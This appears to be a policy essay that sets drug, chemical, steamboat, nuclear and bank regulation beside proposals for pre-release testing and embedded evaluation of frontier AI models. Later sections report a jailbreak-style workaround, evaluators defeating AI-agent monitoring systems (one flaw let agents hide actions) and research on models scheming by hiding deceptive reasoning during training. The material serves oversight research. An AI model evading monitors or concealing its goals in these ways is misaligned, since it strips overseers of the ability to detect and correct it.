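Registers and questionnaires collect facts that firms already have. A company that has never tested its product can answer every question honestly without telling officials anything about the danger. Some laws solve this problem by barring the sale of a product until its maker submits evidence about its safety, so the firm has to investigate that first.

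### How American drug law came to demand evidence

In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. No law required a toxicity test, and the company checked only the flavour, appearance and fragrance. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the stock only because the label said "elixir", which implied that the product contained alcohol when it did not.

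Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, the maker of a new drug had to submit safety test results to the FDA before selling it. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the application took effect automatically, so a drug could go on sale because the agency was slow or indecisive.

This default nearly let thalidomide onto the American market. In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the sedative, which was already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, thought the safety evidence was weak and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe limb malformations in newborns, and it eventually harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. Merrell never got permission to sell it in the United States, but it had given more than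 two million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors as research. It did not have to tell the FDA about these trials in advance.

Congress amended the law in 1962. Companies now had to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people, and they could not sell it until the agency actively approved it. They also had to show from well-controlled studies that the drug worked. This last requirement came out of Senator Estes Kefauver's long investigation of the drug industry and had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

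The efficacy requirement also provides the best evidence that such a rule produces new information. The FDA applied it to drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone, and the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the evidence. By 1984 the agency had classed 1,051 of 3,443 products (about 31%) as not effective. In many cases this meant that the maker lacked adequate evidence that the drug worked, not that studies had shown it to be ineffective. Even so, doctors had prescribed some of these products for decades when nobody knew whether they worked.

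### What a drug company has to file today

A modern application takes years, and the company produces most of the evidence at its own expense:

1. **Permission for human trials.** The company files its laboratory and animal results with a plan for the first trial. It may start after 30 days unless the FDA stops it.
2. **Phase 1.** A few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can study safety and dose.
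3. **Phase 2.** Up to a few hundred patients take it, which gives a first indication of whether it works.
4. **Phase 3.** Several hundred to several thousand patients take part, usually with random assignment to the drug or a comparison treatment. The company specifies the main outcome, such as deaths within a year, before the trial begins.
5. **Application.** The company submits its results along with data on individual patients, so FDA statisticians can redo the analysis.
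6. **Review.** For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application, or six months for a priority drug. If it misses the target, the company still has to wait.
7. **After approval.** The company must report serious unexpected side effects within 15 days, and the FDA can require further studies. Major manufacturing changes need approval too.

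The later trials often surprise the companies themselves. In 2017 the FDA published 22 cases in which phase 3 trials contradicted promising phase 2 results, and in 21 of them the phase 3 trial failed to show that the drug worked. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved.

Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If each patient has a chance *r* of some side effect, the chance that none of *n* patients has it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *r* ≈ 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases therefore cannot rule out a rate of about 1 in 1,000. If ten million people later take the drug, 10,000 of them could be harmed. Short trials can also miss harms that take time to appear. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

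### Chemicals: notice without tests

Congress gave chemical makers a much lighter duty. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it manufactured a new chemical. The notice described the substance, its intended uses and the expected volume. The company had to include any test data it already had, but it did not have to run new tests.

GAO reported in 2005 that, by the EPA's estimate, companies volunteered health or safety test data in only about 15% of their notices for new chemicals. When data were missing, EPA scientists predicted toxicity from chemicals with similar structures. The agency could demand tests, but generally it first had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people would be exposed to it, which was hard to do without data. Of the roughly 62,000 chemicals already on the market when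 reviews began, the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200.

The two laws gave companies nearly opposite incentives. Suppose safety tests cost K, the right to sell is worth V, and q is the chance that the results will satisfy the regulator. Under drug law the company tests when

q × V > K

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company could sell a chemical without testing it, so testing cost money and gained the company little. If it did test and the results were bad, it had to report them to the government. A company acting only in its own interest would therefore have avoided testing.

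The burden of proof determines how much the state learns, but a heavy burden does not always produce evidence. When approval is worth little to a company, as with a drug for a very rare disease, the company may abandon the product, leaving regulators without data and patients without the drug. To address this, Congress has offered tax credits and a period of market exclusivity for such drugs since 1983.

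A 2016 reform moved the chemicals law, which had subjected companies to little scrutiny, partway towards the drug model. The EPA must now reach a decision on every new chemical before manufacture begins. If it has too little information to judge the risk, it must restrict the chemical, and it can order tests without writing a full regulation. If the EPA misses its deadline, it must refund the fee, but the company has to keep waiting. Congress still did not require a minimum set of tests with every notice. GAO found in 2023 that the EPA typically finished fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days, so companies faced long delays.

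### What drug review costs

Delaying a drug's approval can also kill people. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and done patients more harm than good. His critics replied that the decline had started before 1962 and that some of the missing drugs would not have worked. According to the opinion piece *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, the FDA first approved propranolol, one of the heart drugs called beta blockers, three years after it became available in Europe, and experts estimate that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year.

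In 1992, Congress responded to complaints about delay by letting the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting review targets. GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the agency's drug programme, which makes it faster but also dependent on the industry it regulates.

Researchers disagree about how faster review affected safety. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were about five times higher for the deadline group, although withdrawals were rare, the estimate was imprecise, and FDA staff disputed the data. The same year, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life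 and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years. Both findings could be right, since faster review may help patients overall even if rushing to meet a deadline makes individual decisions worse.

### Early access to AI models

The US government first got access to unreleased frontier models by asking developers for it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in 2024 with the body now called CAISI, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. All five major American developers now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

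A customer could not run those tests, so the agreements give the government new information. But they don't require a company to stay in the programme or delay a release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) objects that CAISI is too close to industry and contrasts AI with medicine, where the FDA sets the framework for clinical trials. But drug companies also run their own trials, and the FDA can rely on the results because it can reject a badly designed trial and reanalyse the patient data.

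Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, made the same comparison in May. He said the administration was studying an order under which models would be released after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026). The order Trump signed in June did not require such proof. Both it and the May draft ruled out mandatory licensing, as Tech Policy Press pointed out.

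Companies and officials argued mostly about how long the government should have a model before release. According to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, the draft order allowed up to 90 days, while some companies wanted 14. Trump was due to sign on 21 May but refused hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, quotes a former White House lawyer who called the shorter period a minor win for the industry and said the rest of the document was practically unchanged.

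*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) covers only cyber capabilities. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. It may also help choose those partners.

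Who has to produce the evidence matters more than how many days the government has to review it. FDA reviewers spend ten months checking work that took a company years. Under the June order, a developer does not have to submit any test results, so officials have at most 30 days to produce their own. If developers had to submit complete test records, 14 days might be enough to check them, but even 90 days could be too short for officials starting from scratch to find a subtle problem.

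The NSA also sets the threshold and judges models against it, with no outside check on either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they do not depend on money from developers. Just Security describes the benchmark as the groundwork for a mandatory regime. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the benchmark is sound, because the White House kept the finished framework private. It also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

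### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Within days of the June order, the government showed that it could also remove a model from the market. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5. In the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI (the British government's AI testing institute), private testers and Anthropic staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that broadly unlocks the capabilities the safeguards block.

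On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

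The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the workaround that Amazon and five other companies had found gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, that the flaws it found were minor, and that rival models could find them too. TechCentral adds that in one case Fable 5 also generated code that exploited a flaw.

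The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the model went offline (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). GovConWire lists four commitments that Anthropic made to the government, starting with expanded access before release. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). A developer that declines to join the voluntary programme now has to consider that the government may shut off its model.

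The threat gives companies a reason to cooperate, but it is a poor way to obtain evidence. A drug company knows roughly what the FDA wants to see. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that after Fable 5, nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. A developer cannot design tests to meet an unknown standard. It also has less reason to tell officials about a new jailbreak if they might respond by shutting down the product. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process that Congress has written into law.

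### Rival designs for a reviewing body

In July Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would pay for it, and independent experts would hold most of the board seats. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release so the body could test them for cyber, biological and deception risks. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to enter the American market. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the legal power to block unsafe models.

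FINRA works partly because stockbrokers generally have to join it. Hassabis's body could not require membership in its first phase. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission quoted by TechCentral, has noted that comparable international standards bodies worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. Amodei's agency would have power over companies from the start, but the power to block a release does not by itself produce evidence. The FAA publishes detailed requirements, and an aircraft maker must show that its design meets them. An AI agency with no list of required tests would be closer to the EPA under the 2016 chemicals law.

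Neither design fully solves the problem that Fable 5 exposed. Hassabis's body would test models against a published protocol and have flaws found later repaired through an orderly process, but TechCentral points out that the government would keep its export controls and could still bypass that process. Neither body could recall a model after its developer had published the weights.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would make review mandatory. Developers would give the NSA access to covered models before release and again after substantial changes, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review that officials could extend by another 30 days. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could release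 the model, much as drug companies could under the 1938 law.

| Rule | What the firm files | Must it run new tests? | If officials miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug law, 1938 | Evidence of safety | Yes | Firm may sell |
| Drug law, 1962 | Evidence of safety and efficacy | Yes | Firm must wait |
| Chemicals law, 1976 | Notice and existing data | Rarely | Firm may manufacture |
| Chemicals law, 2016 | Notice and existing data | If the EPA orders them | Firm must wait |
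| AI order, June 2026 | Nothing; may offer access | No | Firm may release |
| American AI Security Act (pending) | Model access and information on training, tests and plans | Unclear | Firm may release |

### How far the drug analogy holds

A drug trial measures an outcome that the company and the regulator both accept. To test whether a pill prevents strokes, researchers count strokes. AI evaluators have no measure so widely accepted for deception or loss of control. Cyber capability comes closer, because testers can check whether a model breaks into a specified system, so the narrow scope of the June order makes some sense. But officials still have to decide how much cyber capability is too much, while a drug regulator can weigh a side effect against the illness the drug treats.

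One simulation suggests that a classified benchmark may be hard to train for and still measure the wrong thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which six AI developers gradually learn which abilities a benchmark rewards. When the evaluator withheld the test questions and their weights, the gap between benchmark scores and user satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but widened on a few. The paper uses the simulation to suggest hypotheses, and the simulation concerns satisfaction rather than danger.

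The arithmetic of rare harms also applies to AI. A developer can run a million test conversations far more cheaply than a drug company can recruit 3,000 patients. If none goes wrong, the failure rate is probably below 3 in a million, but a model that handles a billion conversations a week could still fail 3,000 times a week. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. This is less likely to hold for AI than for drugs, because some users search for jailbreaks, while patients do not look for ways to make a pill more dangerous.

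A drug also stays the same after approval, apart from manufacturing changes that the regulator can review, but AI developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. It calls for auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change.

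The FDA already has a way to handle changes to medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can file a plan that lists the changes it expects to make and the tests it will run on each. If the agency authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A frontier developer could file a similar plan for retraining a model, connecting it to new tools or loosening its safeguards. But the plan would have to be much longer, because a general-purpose model, unlike a medical device, has no stated purpose.

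## Inspectors stationed inside firms

The evidence a firm files with a regulator covers what the firm tested, on the dates it tested. To learn what happens between tests, or what the firm has overlooked, officials have to send someone to look. Most inspectors visit and leave, but at American nuclear plants and the largest American banks, government inspectors work on site permanently. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators similar access to their companies. But these evaluators would come from private organisations and could not order the companies to do anything.

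### Steamboat inspection under two laws

Steamboat boiler explosions began killing people within a decade of Robert Fulton's first commercial service in 1807. Congress at first left the problem to "intellect and practical science", according to a history published by the U.S. Department of Defense. In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, began investigating why boilers burst, and the Treasury paid for its apparatus. Historians often call this funding the first federal research grant.

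Some engineers blamed the explosions on hydrogen, which they thought formed when water touched red-hot iron. The institute's committee tested the idea and rejected it. It found that an ordinary, gradual rise in pressure could burst a boiler, and that iron plates weakened badly when low water let them overheat. It also found a flaw in a common safety device, a metal plug meant to melt and release steam when the boiler got too hot. Under pressure, the part of the alloy that melted first oozed out, and the metal left in the plug had a higher melting point.

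In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati. More than 300 people were probably aboard, and 117 survived, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. That July, Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. Under the act, a steamboat owner applied to a federal judge, who appointed inspectors with no stake in making engines or boilers. They inspected the hull once a year and the boilers every six months, and the owner paid each of them $5 an inspection. The owner could not get a licence without their certificate.

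The act specified no test and only required inspectors to examine the boiler and give an opinion on whether it was "sound and fit for use". They earned nothing unless an owner called on them, so in a port with several inspectors, a strict one risked losing work.

The explosions continued, and seven of them killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed a stronger law in August 1852, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. Under that law, the president appointed nine supervising inspectors, according to Mystic Seaport Museum's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*. In each listed port, the customs collector, the district judge and the supervising inspector chose two local inspectors, one for hulls and one for boilers, and the Treasury secretary approved them. The local inspectors received fixed salaries from the Treasury, and owners paid their fees to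 the customs office.

The U.S. Congress also told the inspectors what to measure. They filled each boiler with water and pumped it above the pressure at which it would run, to one and a half times that pressure for high-pressure boilers and one and a third times for low-pressure ones. The standard high-pressure boiler was 42 inches across, with iron plates a quarter of an inch thick, and could run at up to 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by comparing their strength with this standard. By the usual engineering formula, a boiler of diameter D and plate thickness t, both in inches, could safely run at

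P = 110 × (42 / D) × (t / 0.25)

so a boiler 48 inches across with the same plates could run at about 96 pounds. Inspectors could also put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach, because crews sometimes weighted the valves down to go faster.

Deaths fell sharply after the 1852 law. By one widely cited count, explosions on the western rivers killed more than 1,100 people in the five years to 1852 and a little over 200 in the five years from 1854. An econometric study, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, finds that the 1852 law greatly reduced explosions at first, but finds no such effect for the 1838 law. It also finds that boilers had been getting steadily safer per passenger-mile from the beginning, and suggests that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation did. The two are hard to separate, since inspectors who understood boilers better could write better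 rules.

Expert inspectors could also back the wrong technology. The new service promoted a patented safety guard that working engineers fought, and *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) treats the device as a failure. Annual inspections left long gaps in which a boat could become unsafe. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and killed well over 1,000 people, about two weeks after inspectors had certified her. After the inspection, her crew had hastily repaired a boiler and taken on several times her permitted load.

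### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at reactors in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It now keeps at least two inspectors at each plant, according to the GovAI paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

Federal rules require the operator to give the inspectors free office space and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees. The inspectors must still follow the site's security and radiation rules. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way unless the inspector asks them to.

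A resident inspector usually starts the day in the control room, reading the overnight logs and asking the operators about anything unusual. The inspector then attends the plant's morning meeting and reviews new entries in its corrective action system, where employees record faults. The inspector spends the rest of the day walking through the plant, watching maintenance and tests, and checking that the equipment's condition matches the paperwork. Inspectors do some of this work at night and on weekends. Specialists from a regional office visit to inspect areas such as welding and radiation protection. The NRC publishes the inspection reports and grades each finding by its importance to safety.

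Resident inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) live for years near the plants they inspect, which creates a risk of *regulatory capture*, where an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. To limit this risk, the NRC normally moves inspectors after seven years at most and bars them from owning shares in the companies they regulate. The NRC pays their salaries and recovers most of its budget from fees on the industry, so operators pay for their own inspections but cannot choose their inspectors or cut their pay. Resident inspectors cannot shut a reactor down on their own authority, but they can call officials who can.

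### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, was holding back water at over 2,000 pounds per square inch. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant rapidly.

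Signs had been appearing for years. Rust-coloured particles clogged the filters on the radiation monitors so quickly that staff changed them every day or two instead of every month. Boric acid kept coating the air coolers in the containment building. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, staff photographed reddish deposits running down the lid. NRC inspectors knew about some of these symptoms, but the NRC's own review concluded that the agency had failed to combine information it already had. GAO blamed oversight that did not produce accurate information about the plant.

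The NRC also had a chance to act in time. In 2001 it asked operators of similar reactors to check for cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid. Its staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse by the end of the year, but the agency let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had made this decision largely to reduce the financial impact on the plant's operator, FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about past inspections of the lid, and it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

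Being stationed at the plant did not help the inspectors much with a danger they did not recognise. They had access to the building, but they needed somebody who knew that rust in an air filter could mean a hole in a reactor. The NRC afterwards changed its training and how it used reports from other plants.

### Examiners in large banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps examiners permanently at the largest ones. Charnock and colleagues put the cut-off at $500 billion in assets. Examiners may inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They spend much of their time reading internal risk reports, meeting managers, testing samples of loans and checking whether the bank has fixed earlier problems. They list serious problems as "matters requiring attention". Examiners' findings are confidential, unlike the NRC's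 reports. The OCC pays examiners out of fees it charges the banks it supervises, and senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have supervised.

In the 2012 "London Whale" case, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives that traders in its London office had bought. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the portfolio had tripled to $157 billion in three months, and that the traders' unit had broken internal risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. The bank's routine reports to the OCC showed some of these breaches, but examiners did not follow up. In January the bank had also adopted a new risk model that cut the unit's measured risk by about half. The OCC received notice of the change but did not question it. Examiners learned how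 large the trades were after newspapers reported on them in April.

JPMorgan had also left important data out of what it sent, and the OCC had tolerated missing reports. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had planned to examine the same unit in 2010 but never did. Sixty-five examiners were few for a bank with over 250,000 employees, and they mostly saw the parts of it that they had asked about.

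Silicon Valley Bank was smaller and had a dedicated Federal Reserve team instead of a large resident staff. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and invested much of the new money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next day.

The Fed's supervisors had found many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings at the time, about three times as many as its peers. In 2022 officials lowered its management rating and began preparing an agreement to make it fix its weaknesses, but seven months later they were still working on it. The Fed's own review said that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was, and had not pushed hard enough to get the problems they found fixed. Staff described pressure to reduce the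 burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, which another examiner at the bank would not have changed.

### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets some employees of manufacturers approve work on its behalf. It used to appoint these employees individually, and many reported to FAA engineers. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company itself selected and managed them. By the late 2010s, roughly 1,500 Boeing employees were doing this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

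Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a flight control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know about the change. The FAA initially kept most of the aircraft's certification plans for its own review, but by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

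Boeing's delegated staff understood the aircraft better than outsiders could, but they depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 internal survey obtained by congressional investigators, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA authority to approve the people who do this work and prohibited interference with them. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA put more of its own inspectors in Boeing's factories.

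Delegating inspection to AI developers is tempting because the people best able to test a frontier model mostly work for the company that made it. Developers already delegate further than Boeing did, by using their own models to grade other models during training. Charnock and colleagues note that this practice is widespread and that the graders can be fooled or systematically biased.

### Three studies of inspection

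The best evidence on how to pay inspectors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. From 2009 to 2011, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. In the other half:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
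- auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool;
- independent engineers repeated about a fifth of the readings, also at random;
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings sat just below the limit. In the reformed half, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked in both halves at the same time and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the choice of auditors does not fully explain the difference. Plants in the reformed half also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

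An auditor who cares only about money will report a violation when

d × L > F

where d is the chance that somebody rechecks the reading, L is what the auditor loses if caught, and F is the future business the auditor gives up by annoying the client. The common pool brought F close to zero, and the rechecks raised d. With a fifth of readings rechecked, an auditor who falsified ten had about an 89% chance of facing at least one recheck (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The researchers changed several things at once, however, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

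David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied whether government inspections make workplaces safer. They compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety agency had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close. Because the agency chose at random, differences between the firms probably don't explain the improvement. But these officials visited workplaces rather than being stationed in them, found familiar hazards such as unguarded machines, and could impose fines. An evaluator looking for deception in a language model has no comparable list of known hazards to check.

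Supervisors are not assigned to banks at random, so Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared similar banks that received different amounts of supervision. Federal Reserve staff records show that the largest banks in each of its 12 districts get extra attention from supervisors. A bank may be among the five largest in one district, while a bank of the same size in New York ranks far lower. The banks that received more attention made less risky loans, had steadier earnings and suffered less in industry downturns, and they grew and earned as much as the others. The matched banks could still have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

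The three studies support choosing and paying inspectors independently of the firms they inspect, and they suggest that attention from officials with legal powers can reduce harm at little cost to firms. None of them compares resident inspectors with visiting ones, so whether stationing inspectors permanently adds anything remains a matter of judgement.

### Embedded assessments of AI developers

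In an *embedded assessment*, an outside evaluator works inside an AI developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Evaluators have usually tested models over the internet shortly before release, which reveals little about how a company uses its models internally. The July break-in at Hugging Face began with such internal use.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Changing one setting made an agent's activity appear to come from another source, so the system stopped monitoring it. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

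METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then worked at OpenAI. In one project they investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI initially gave them two days on site and later extended this to six. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, each organisation sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

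On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting a team of outside reviewers with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" too. GovAI published its paper nine days later. Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions:

| Question | Main options | What they recommend |
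|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on those agents; model alignment | All three at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of comparable employees |
| How long do they stay? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When do they come? | Ad hoc, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Scheduled and event-based visits until a continuous presence is feasible |
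| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all of these in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody, a senior employee, the board, the government | A senior employee, then the board; eventually the government |

Companies have reasons to hesitate about hosting evaluators, who may overhear trade secrets and whose findings about a failure may end up in court. Charnock and colleagues note that a court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They suggest having evaluators use company-owned devices, escorting them, and requiring a waiting period before they can join a competitor. Ordinary employees can often move straight to a rival, so an evaluator under such terms might pose less risk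 than they do.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, focuses on evaluators' independence. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. They ask each company to embed several evaluation organisations that have different expertise, are not owned by the company, and have no other significant business with it. They say evaluators should control their own reports, speak directly to the company's board, have the access of senior risk staff, and be protected from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unflattering report. Several signatories lead organisations that do this kind of work, so they have an interest in more of it, though the conditions would also restrict them.

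### Looking at a model during training

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argued in July that evaluators need to see how a company trains a model as well as the finished model. Its main concern is *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to its paper *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), a scheming model can escape detection if it avoids suspicious actions while anyone is watching and people cannot understand its reasoning. Training may gradually produce both conditions. A model might reason openly about deceiving its graders halfway through training, then stop showing this reasoning by the end because training has hidden it without removing the goal. Evaluators who tested only the finished model would miss the earlier reasoning.

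Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Apollo proposes three levels of access:

1. Evaluators test the checkpoints.
2. They inspect the training data and the tasks on which the developer rewarded the model.
3. They review what the developer did when something looked wrong.

The last of these matters because repeatedly retraining a model until its reasoning looks harmless may only teach it to look harmless. Inspectors can do all this while training continues, so it need not delay a release.

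Some evidence suggests that relevant behaviour changes during training. In a study of OpenAI's o3 cited by Charnock and colleagues, the share of cases where the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. But a model can notice a test without scheming, and nobody has yet caught a frontier model scheming consistently in ordinary use. Apollo itself is very uncertain whether scheming would be easier to detect during training, and hopes to investigate. Still, sharing a checkpoint takes little effort, and an early one may show signs that later training hides, just as the rust at Davis-Besse was easier to see before anyone cleaned it off.

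### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo will put six people inside the company for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and will retest OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems.

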